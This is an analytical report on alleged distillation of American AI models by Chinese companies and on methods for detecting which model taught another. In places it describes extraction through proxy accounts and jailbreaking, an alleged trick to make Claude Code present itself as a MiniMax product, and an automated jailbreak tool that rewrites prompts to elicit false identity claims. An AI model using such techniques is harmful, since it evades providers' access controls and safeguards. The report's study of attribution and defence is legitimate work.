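Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that presents the company as both victim and hero. Google's report is still useful because it doesn't fit the common view that distillation is a purely Chinese activity. Providers that look mainly for Chinese developers will mostly find them, and American companies have had little reason to publicise one another's conduct.

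Google's and Anthropic's records have the same limits as OpenAI's. A provider can count requests, link accounts through payments and timing, see which skills the prompts covered and keep a copy of every reply, but it can't see whether the recipient trains a model on the replies or how much that model improves as a result.

### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of executive departments and agencies a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" and promised to work with American companies to identify their activities.

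ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a memo in which Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking. The number is close to Anthropic's figure of 24,000. Kratsios may also have had government intelligence, but the memo is not clearly independent of what the companies had already reported.

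Kratsios was more cautious about the results. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, he concedes in the memo that distillers can't reproduce the full abilities of American models and can only make similar ones that they sell for less. The newspaper also describes the campaigns as breaking into American networks, which is different from sending prompts through proxy accounts.

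The memo also warns that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But the experiments on refusals suggest that a student model may never learn the safeguards in the first place.

The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them.

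### The agencies' advisory

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (AA26-251A) accuses six Chinese companies. CyberInsider reports that the Claude version in the entry on Z.ai is Opus 4.8.

| Company | Alleged period | Alleged teachers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
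| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |

Software engineering and agent skills are recurring targets in the entries, as they are in Anthropic's accusations. Alibaba allegedly also wanted customer-service dialogue and image creation. The agencies allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This could help with distillation because a student model trained on such replies would be less likely to call itself Claude. DeepSeek's V3 had a similar problem, sometimes calling itself ChatGPT.

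The advisory adds StepFun and Z.ai to the companies Anthropic accused, and dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign in Anthropic's letter. But the list of Moonshot's alleged teacher models, like DeepSeek's, has odd entries. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, and GPT-3, which was years out of date by mid-2025. It also lists both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are the same model. The agencies may have compiled the list from model names in intercepted or shared records, without establishing that each model contributed to training.

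The agencies make a much stronger claim than the White House did in April. They write that the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They report billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures, which total about 45 million exchanges with Claude alone.

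The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies valued the outputs, but not that their models depend on them. A developer might buy millions of replies because they are cheap, even if they help only a little. The six companies also differ from one another. The claim of dependence would be stronger if the agencies had compared the outputs with the rest of each company's training, or shown that a company's models got worse when it lost access.

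The agencies also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence assessments conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%. The advisory doesn't give the basis for this judgment. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged", which goes further than the agencies' wording. By September 2026, awareness alone meant little, because American officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators and the accusations had been in the news. It would matter much more if the government had known of the campaigns when they began, or had helped the companies gain access.

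The agencies recommend, among other measures, that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers, but also report that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and using it to copy Claude Fable 5. The September advisory likewise alleges that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

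Neither Kratsios nor the agencies published evidence that would let outsiders check this. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. If Moonshot did obtain better chips, they could also explain part of its progress.

Moonshot's Randy Xia mocked the accusation. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Lambert also objects that Fable 5 came out too late to have shaped K3.

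The blogger ignacyr, in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, counts 37 days between the two releases. The difference arises because Anthropic first released Fable 5 in early June. According to eWeek, a government restriction took effect on 12 June. The model returned on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had a few days in June and about two weeks in July to collect outputs.

This timing rules out Fable 5 as the foundation of K3, because pretraining a model of that size takes weeks or months, and most of it must have been over before Fable 5 existed. K3 could still have been fine-tuned on Fable 5's outputs. A developer that already has prompts, accounts and software can switch teacher models quickly, as MiniMax allegedly did within a day. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, four days in June would have yielded about 2.6 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens each, that is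 26 billion tokens, more than the entire fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3.

Moonshot would still have had to filter the text, train on it, run any further RL and test the result, all in about a month. K3's use of multi-teacher distillation could have made this easier, because Moonshot could have improved one specialist with Fable's outputs and merged it with the others near the end. Fable 5's outputs could therefore have contributed late in K3's development, but there is no public evidence that they did, and a large contribution is unlikely in the time available.

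Some people have found K3's answers similar to Claude's. Even if the similarity comes from distillation, it doesn't point to Fable 5 in particular, because the agencies list five older Claude models among Moonshot's teachers, and Moonshot had much longer to collect their outputs. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* says that distillation, probably largely from Fable, is part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it. K3's practical performance may be about what would be expected of a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights.

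The American government also had to avoid condemning distillation in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that, in the same week, Kratsios called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. Distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let the administration punish Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American businesses rely on.

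### China's replies

The Chinese government first replied directly on 27 July, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry did not name any of these companies. It also cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

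The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This objection is reasonable for Fable 5 and K3 but weak in general, because we would also expect a short lag if a company continually collected outputs from each new model.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over the material they trained on. But the American complaint is mainly about thousands of accounts that hid who was using them. A company that trains on the outputs of a downloadable Chinese model, under a licence that allows it, hasn't evaded anyone's access controls.

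After the September advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

Chinese officials were apparently more flexible in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, cites an American official's account that US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to this account, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. This defence is not an admission that the alleged campaigns took place, but it is easier to reconcile with them than the ministry's claim that the accusations are baseless.

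### Reuters' review of Chinese documents

For the same investigation, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Some of these documents have an advantage over providers' logs, because the people who collected the outputs describe how they used them for training.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

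Alibaba researchers published a more systematic method in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored the replies, and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. They also described training a smaller model to do this planning.

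A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a developer can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Reuters also found Chinese companies developing software to automate the process, and workers who specialise in preparing material for it.

The Alibaba paper is the most relevant to the American accusations, because it shows that Alibaba's researchers used a competitor's outputs to train the company's models. But it doesn't show that those outputs went into a flagship Qwen model, or that Alibaba ran the campaign Anthropic alleges. The other two examples are ordinary academic research of a kind also common outside China, such as the s1 experiment. The number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax is about 1,200 times the size of the bilingual dataset.

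An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents by Chinese military and security-linked researchers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that the researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. This gives some support to Anthropic's warning that distilled abilities could reach the military, although papers and patents don't show whether any of the systems entered service.

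The Chinese government documents promote distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and spread it through the country's industry. For example, a manufacturing policy package that eight agencies published in January 2026 supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models. But the documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a factory could follow the policy by distilling a Chinese one. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one some American officials have drawn.

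Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

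## Open-weight models trained on closed-model outputs

Most of the Chinese developers accused of distillation publish the weights of at least some of their models. If such a model was trained on the outputs of a closed one, people who never had an account with the closed model's provider can benefit too.

Some open-weight models are known to have been trained on closed models' outputs because their developers documented it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites OLMo 2, an American research model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies, and Dream-7B, whose training data included replies from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

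### From a closed model to its students' students

The table follows a closed model's outputs through five steps.

| Step | Lost | Added | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closed model answers prompts | The weights, most token probabilities, usually the full reasoning trace | A collection of text that the recipient keeps | The provider, by closing accounts or limiting replies |
| A developer trains a student on the text | Skills the prompts did not cover, often refusals | The student's own pretraining and RL | The student's developer, or a government with power over it |
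| The developer publishes the student's weights | Control over who uses the model and how | Free copies with visible reasoning and token probabilities | The developer, until the first download |
| Others fine-tune the published model | Often some general ability, and the record of where the training text came from | A special skill, language or style | Each new developer; a website can delete its copy but not those already downloaded |
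| Someone trains a new student on the published model's outputs | Part of what the first student had learned | Another developer's pretraining and RL | The new student's developer |

The closed model's provider has technical control only over the first step, when a developer obtains the model's outputs. Closing accounts after publication does not affect copies people have already downloaded. The first developer pays for the outputs, filters them and risks being caught, and later developers can train on the result without doing any of this themselves.

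When a developer publishes a student model's weights, later developers can also see its full reasoning and token probabilities, which the closed model's API withheld. They can therefore use on-policy distillation with the student as teacher, which is impossible with most closed models. The student is probably a weaker teacher than the closed model, but developers can use better methods to distill it and query it as often as they like.

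Each round of distillation usually loses some ability. Suppose a closed model scores 85 on a test and two developers each start with a model that scores 40. The first developer distils the closed model and closes 60% of the 45-point gap, reaching 67. The second distils the first developer's model and closes 60% of the 27-point gap, reaching about 56. The second developer has therefore closed only 36% of the original gap (0.6 × 0.6). This calculation assumes that neither developer improves its model in any other way. With good filtering and its own RL, the second developer may match or even overtake the first.

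The fourth step is by far the most common. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Such counts usually include compressed copies and small adaptations, so they measure reuse more than new ability. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba's campaign to collect outputs began in April, so none of those derivatives can contain them. But the count indicates how many developers a later Qwen model could reach if Alibaba trained it on such outputs.

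### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

The American company Thinking Machines Lab documented the last step in its announcement of Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights released on 15 July 2026. The company pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then began post-training with SFT on examples generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 comes from Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, Moonshot built it by training an earlier base model on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

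Thinking Machines Lab used only a small fraction of the computing power for SFT and most of it for RL, in which Inkling made over 30 million attempts at tasks, about six times as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The company reports that Inkling's reasoning scores rose throughout the RL. The table compares the finished model's percentage scores with those of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model at the time.

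| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.8 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.4 | 29.7 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 76.8 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 36.9 | 43.9 | 68.3 |

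Inkling performs roughly as well as Kimi K2.5 on four of these tests and clearly better on two. The scores don't show how much Kimi K2.5 contributed, because Thinking Machines Lab gives none for Inkling just before or after the SFT. Given the amount of RL that followed, Kimi K2.5's text probably served mainly as a cold start, and another open model could have supplied one. The company also added its own safeguards. Inkling refused 78% of harmful requests in one test, compared with 54% for Kimi K2.5.

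Nobody has shown publicly that Claude's outputs were used to train Kimi K2.5 in particular. If they were, they also influenced Inkling indirectly. Thinking Machines Lab would not have needed access to Claude, and Anthropic's account and prompt records would not show the influence on Inkling.

The documentation of Inkling's origin is already incomplete. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the standard summary for prospective users, describes some of the training data only as "synthetically generated or augmented". Unlike the announcement, the card does not name Kimi K2.5 as a source of training data, though it compares the two models' test scores.

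Developers can easily fine-tune an open-weight model or use its outputs to train other models. To demonstrate fine-tuning, Thinking Machines Lab had Inkling write and run a job that trained a copy of itself to avoid the letter "e". The job took about 27 minutes. The company also made a smaller and cheaper model, Inkling-Small, with the same post-training methods, and suggests using it for "generating synthetic data for other models". It released Inkling-Small under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

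### Documented dependencies

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that searches a model's papers, code and dataset pages for every other model or dataset that affected its training, then repeats the search for each of those. For four unusually well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies in chains of up to eight steps. In several cases, the model's own developers had not known about the dependency.

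One of these chains leads back to a closed model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. ScholarQA, a system that used this model, produced some of the fine-tuning data for DR Tulu, an open research model. In other chains, models filtered text or judged answers, so they affected a later model without writing any of its training data.

ModSleuth finds only what developers have published, so the 1,060 dependencies are a minimum. A model from a secretive company may appear to have no dependencies, and outsiders then have to infer its origin from its behaviour.

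### Models that name the wrong maker

The best-known sign of distillation is a model that claims to be another company's, as when DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested for this systematically in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. Starting with 50 prompts, they used an automatic jailbreaking tool to rewrite them repeatedly to elicit false claims of identity. GPT-4o mini judged the replies. In the strict version of the test, a reply counted only if the model claimed to be another known model or to come from another known company.

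V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max did this in 25% of attempts, and R1 in 29%. About a third of Qwen-Max's false answers referred to Claude. These figures mean little without a comparison, so the table shows results for two families of open-weight models before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

| Model | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
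| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The base version of Meta's largest model in the test gave a false identity more often than V3 did. The simplest explanation is that the public internet already contained many of ChatGPT's replies, and base models learn to produce text like their training data. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem but still interpret the high scores of base models as a sign of more distillation. That doesn't follow, because training on ChatGPT replies picked up accidentally from web pages could produce the same scores.

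The prompts also caused some of the errors. In the strictest version of the test, Lee and colleagues excluded replies to prompts that already contained names such as ChatGPT or OpenAI, which lowered V3's score to 7% and R1's to 5%. Some models invented a developer for "PersonGPT", a product that does not exist.

A low score also doesn't rule out distillation. The training that turned Qwen2.5's base models into assistants brought their scores almost to zero, so a distilled model given similar training might score low too. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed to distil GPT, did not get the highest score. It usually named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its maker.

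*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites the test as showing that developers distilled Chinese models from Western ones. The test shows that these models had been trained on other models' text, but not that anyone collected that text through an API.

### Similar answers

Lee and colleagues also had a judge model rate how similar two models' answers were in style, logic and content, from 1 to 5. When compared with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an earlier version scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the test's reference answers, and its similarity score rose with each pass through them.

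However, this only shows that training on a set of answers makes a model's answers more like them, not that similar models have trained on each other's outputs. Two good solutions to a mathematics problem may have the same steps because the problem requires them.

The results for reasoning models show that the similarity score can be misleading as a test of distillation. R1's answers scored 4.68 for similarity to those of OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than the 4.50 for OpenAI's own finished o1. DeepSeek's published distilled models, which DeepSeek has documented as trained on R1's text, scored at most 3.78 for similarity to R1. A test based on these scores would therefore find stronger evidence of distillation in R1 than in the models known to be distilled.

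*Who Taught You That?* (2025) similarly found that two simple measures, how similar the answers were and how predictable the teacher's text was to the student model, did not reliably identify the teacher. Grammatical patterns worked better than chance but still produced many errors.

### Choosing among possible teachers

Jang and colleagues improved the grammatical method with a test called SCOUT. It replaces each word in a reply with its grammatical category, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five categories. It then measures how far the suspect model's replies are from each possible teacher's usual pattern. Because some teachers write in a way that is close to everyone's, SCOUT adjusts the distance:

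*Z* = average of (*d* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *d* is the suspect's distance from a candidate teacher on one prompt, *μ* is the average distance of the other candidates from that teacher on the same prompt, and *σ* is the spread of those distances. The candidate with the lowest *Z* is the best match. Suppose a suspect's average distance is 0.30 from model A and 0.25 from model B. If other models are usually 0.40 from A and 0.27 from B, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.04, then *Z* is −2 for A and −0.5 for B, so A is the better match even though B is closer.

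Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that other groups had made from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Ten of these had been trained further without any new text from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 and did not attribute the original Qwen models to R1. A teacher's grammatical patterns can therefore remain detectable in a student model after the student is published and another developer trains it further with RL.

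In a separate experiment with 19 students, SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 when they were trained on mathematics and for 15 when they were trained on conversation. When the true teacher was missing from the list of candidates, SCOUT named no other model. But its accuracy fell sharply when the list included the teacher's close relatives, and later SFT on other text could erase the pattern. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher does not prove that the developer never used it.

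Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher they calculate

score = loss of the earlier version − loss of the suspect,

where the loss measures how unexpected a model finds the teacher's text. A high score means that training between the two versions made this teacher's text more familiar. The method identified the right teacher for 19 students they had trained themselves and for seven public models trained on R1's text.

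The method needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model. It also failed completely when Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its reasoning traces. Most closed providers hide those traces, so the method may work worst for the teachers in the current disputes. It also identified the wrong teacher for 5 of 19 students when the researchers chose the threshold without using the true teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the list.

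Ko, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026) applied a third method to commercial models. They trained versions of one language model to predict text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked which version best predicted a suspect model's text. The method was right about all six distilled models with known teachers. The table shows its results for four recent models whose teachers are unknown.

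| Model | Most similar family | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | Claude | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT | 90.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude | 85.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude | 84.7% |

The test could also assign a text to none of the three families. It did so for at most 0.4% of these models' texts, but for 68% and 75% of the texts from two older models with no reported distillation from these families. The results for MiniMax and Kimi agree with Anthropic's accusations, which rest on separate evidence.

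Ko and colleagues also tested Grok-4.7 and four Korean open-weight models, and all five resembled GPT most. Their developers may all have distilled GPT, or GPT's style may be common in the text that recent models learn from. A strong resemblance to Claude is therefore probably better evidence of distillation than a resemblance to GPT, but it doesn't show whether a developer used Claude's API, a public dataset or another model that had already learned from Claude.

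### Watermarks

A provider can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, which uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to influence which token the model chooses. Readers don't notice the influence, but someone with the key can detect it over many tokens. A student model trained on the text picks up some of the same token preferences. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced a test for this effect and found that training on text without a watermark was hard to detect under realistic conditions. In *TextSeal* (2026), three different watermarks all passed to a 3-billion-weight Qwen model through distillation.

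Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect's text. They calculate how a small model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely. They do the same for the teacher's text under the real key and under many decoy keys, which the provider has never used with customers. After removing changes that ordinary models' text would also cause, they check which key's change is closest to the suspect's. If *b* of the *M* decoys match at least as well as the real key, then

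*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*M* + 1).

If none of 999 decoys is as close a match as the real key, *p* is 0.001. A model that was not trained on Claude's outputs should match the real key no better than a decoy, so the real key would be the closest match by chance in only one test in a thousand. The comparison avoids the false positives that affect tests of style, since a model could write exactly like Claude and still not match Claude's key.

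Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on watermarked reasoning traces. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their test detected 79% of the students with the easiest watermark setting and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the 2024 test. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not prevent detection, but further training on unmarked text weakened it.

Control models are still useful for other watermark tests. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a test flagged 79% and 81% of the texts from students of two watermarked teachers, and 1.3% and 1.4% of the texts from students of unmarked teachers, slightly more than the intended 1%.

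A watermark can't show how a developer got the watermarked text. Customers publish Claude's replies on websites and in datasets, so a developer's model could pick up the watermark even if the developer never queried Claude. A model trained on the outputs of an open-weight model that had itself learned from Claude might also inherit a faint version of the watermark. A provider would therefore need evidence that the signal was too strong to have come from accidental exposure.

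Watermarks can't resolve most of the existing accusations either. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released from August 2026 onward, after R1 and Kimi K3 came out. Cheung cites the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in July 2026 that the government had found American models' watermarks in many Chinese models. Bessent was probably referring to another provider's watermarks or using the word loosely, and nobody can check his claim without the test results.

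### When the teacher is also a student

Lineage tests are hardest to interpret when the possible teachers have learned from one another. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had trained on R1's text. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 came out two months after QwQ's preview version and two months before its final version. Guha and colleagues later trained OpenThinker3 on QwQ-32B's answers. If QwQ did learn from R1, OpenThinker3 is a second-generation student of R1, although its developers used only QwQ as a teacher.

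The same method ranked o1 and QwQ's preview version near the top of R1's possible teachers, which seems to support OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek. Rawat and colleagues also found that R1 shared o1's habit of using unusual characters. On their measure, the effect in R1 was at least 12 times as large as in four students they had trained on o1's outputs. Those students had seen only about 1,000 examples each, so R1 could have learned more from o1 than they did. But the researchers compared R1 with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, which could also explain the size of the effect. They call the result preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

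Such results can easily mislead. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, its most likely teachers were R1 and QwQ's preview version, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese competitors. They suggest that all these models may share a connection to o1, which is hard for the method to recognise because o1's reasoning traces are hidden. They also had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss, so they regard the result as highly uncertain.

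A student model can have several teachers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) found that the teachers of LIMO-v2, a reasoning model, influenced it to different degrees. A test that identifies only one teacher would miss these differences. Rawat and colleagues say nobody knows which model their method would identify if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it.

Open-weight teachers make the original closed model harder to identify and less necessary. A developer that wants data for fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can download Kimi K2.5, read its full reasoning and generate as much text as the developer's hardware allows, without fake accounts or the risk of losing access. For common skills, this may be better than distilling the strongest closed model, because the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Closed models are still valuable for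 skills where open models lag, such as software repair, where Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K2.5 by 18 points.

### Military and police research

Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found both direct distillation of American models and reuse of Chinese ones. In one paper, a unit of the Chinese army distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code, and reported no significant difference in quality. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police collected eight answers per question from OpenAI's InstructGPT, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used them to improve their own model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

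These examples support Reuters' July 2026 review, which found that Chinese military researchers had used American models' outputs. But the abilities involved were modest, and GPT-3.5 and InstructGPT were old models by then. Cheung estimates that such papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, so current projects may use much stronger teacher models.

Some of Cheung's other claims need checking against the original papers. Three endnotes appear to be misplaced. Cheung also cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from a provider, but its title and Cheung's own note describe using distillation to hide a tampered model from the defences of a system that several parties train together.

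According to Cheung, most of the research on public security involves distilling Chinese models. For example, engineers at a smart-city institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilled large security models to run inside street cameras that recognise faces in crowds. OpenAI's terms forbid national-security uses without its approval, but researchers who start from a downloadable Chinese model don't need an OpenAI account, even if that model was trained on OpenAI's outputs.

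## How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Distillation explains a rival's progress to the extent that the rival would be further behind without it. Test scores can measure how far behind the rival is now, but not how far behind it would be without closed models' outputs. A developer that is four months behind today might have been five or twelve months behind without them.

"Without closed models' outputs" can mean that nobody was ever able to collect them, or that providers shut their rivals out from now on. In the first case, the web would contain no ChatGPT replies, and the open-weight models that developers now use as teachers might be weaker. In the second, rivals would still have those replies and models. Companies or governments can still bring about only the second case, and its effect would probably be smaller.

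### Measuring the lag

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight or Chinese models trail the leaders. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

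Two groups looked only at hacking skills. Barry's estimate is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports figures from the British AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
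| Open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | The Decoder | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. It measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1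 December.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on how it is calculated. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that closed models improve in jumps, so an open model rarely has exactly the same score as one of them. Suppose closed models score 300 on day 0 and 340 on day 100, and an open model scores 310 on day 160. The lag is 60 days if counted from the closed model just above it, 160 days if counted from the one just below, and 135 days if counted from day 25, when a straight line between the two closed models passes 310. Raschka counts from the model just above, which tends to give short lags. Release dates also don't show how long a company had a model before releasing it.

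Converting points into months can mislead too. Epoch AI puts the open-weight gap at 8 ECI points and finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would be about seven months, not four. The frontier probably rose faster than that in early 2026, and a gap in months shrinks when the leaders speed up, even if the gap in ability stays the same.

### Why the lag doesn't reveal the cause

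Raschka's figures don't show the lag shrinking as the alleged distillation campaigns grew. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. One might expect the lag to have shrunk if distillation were the main reason that rivals keep up. But the accused companies' chip shortage may have worsened over the same period, in which case distillation could have kept the lag from growing further.

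Amazon's Ergo could serve as a control for estimating the effect of distillation, because Amazon is not among the companies accused of it. Ergo was almost four months further behind the frontier at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Amazon and Moonshot also differ in staff, methods, priorities and experience with large open models, which may explain some of the gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 came within 71 days of the frontier with no reported distillation campaign, which suggests that a company with plenty of chips can get close without one.

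The pattern of Chinese models' strengths and weaknesses is no more informative. CNAS observes that they come closer to American models on software tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern if software skills are easier to extract, but a company with few chips would also produce it by concentrating on commercially useful skills.

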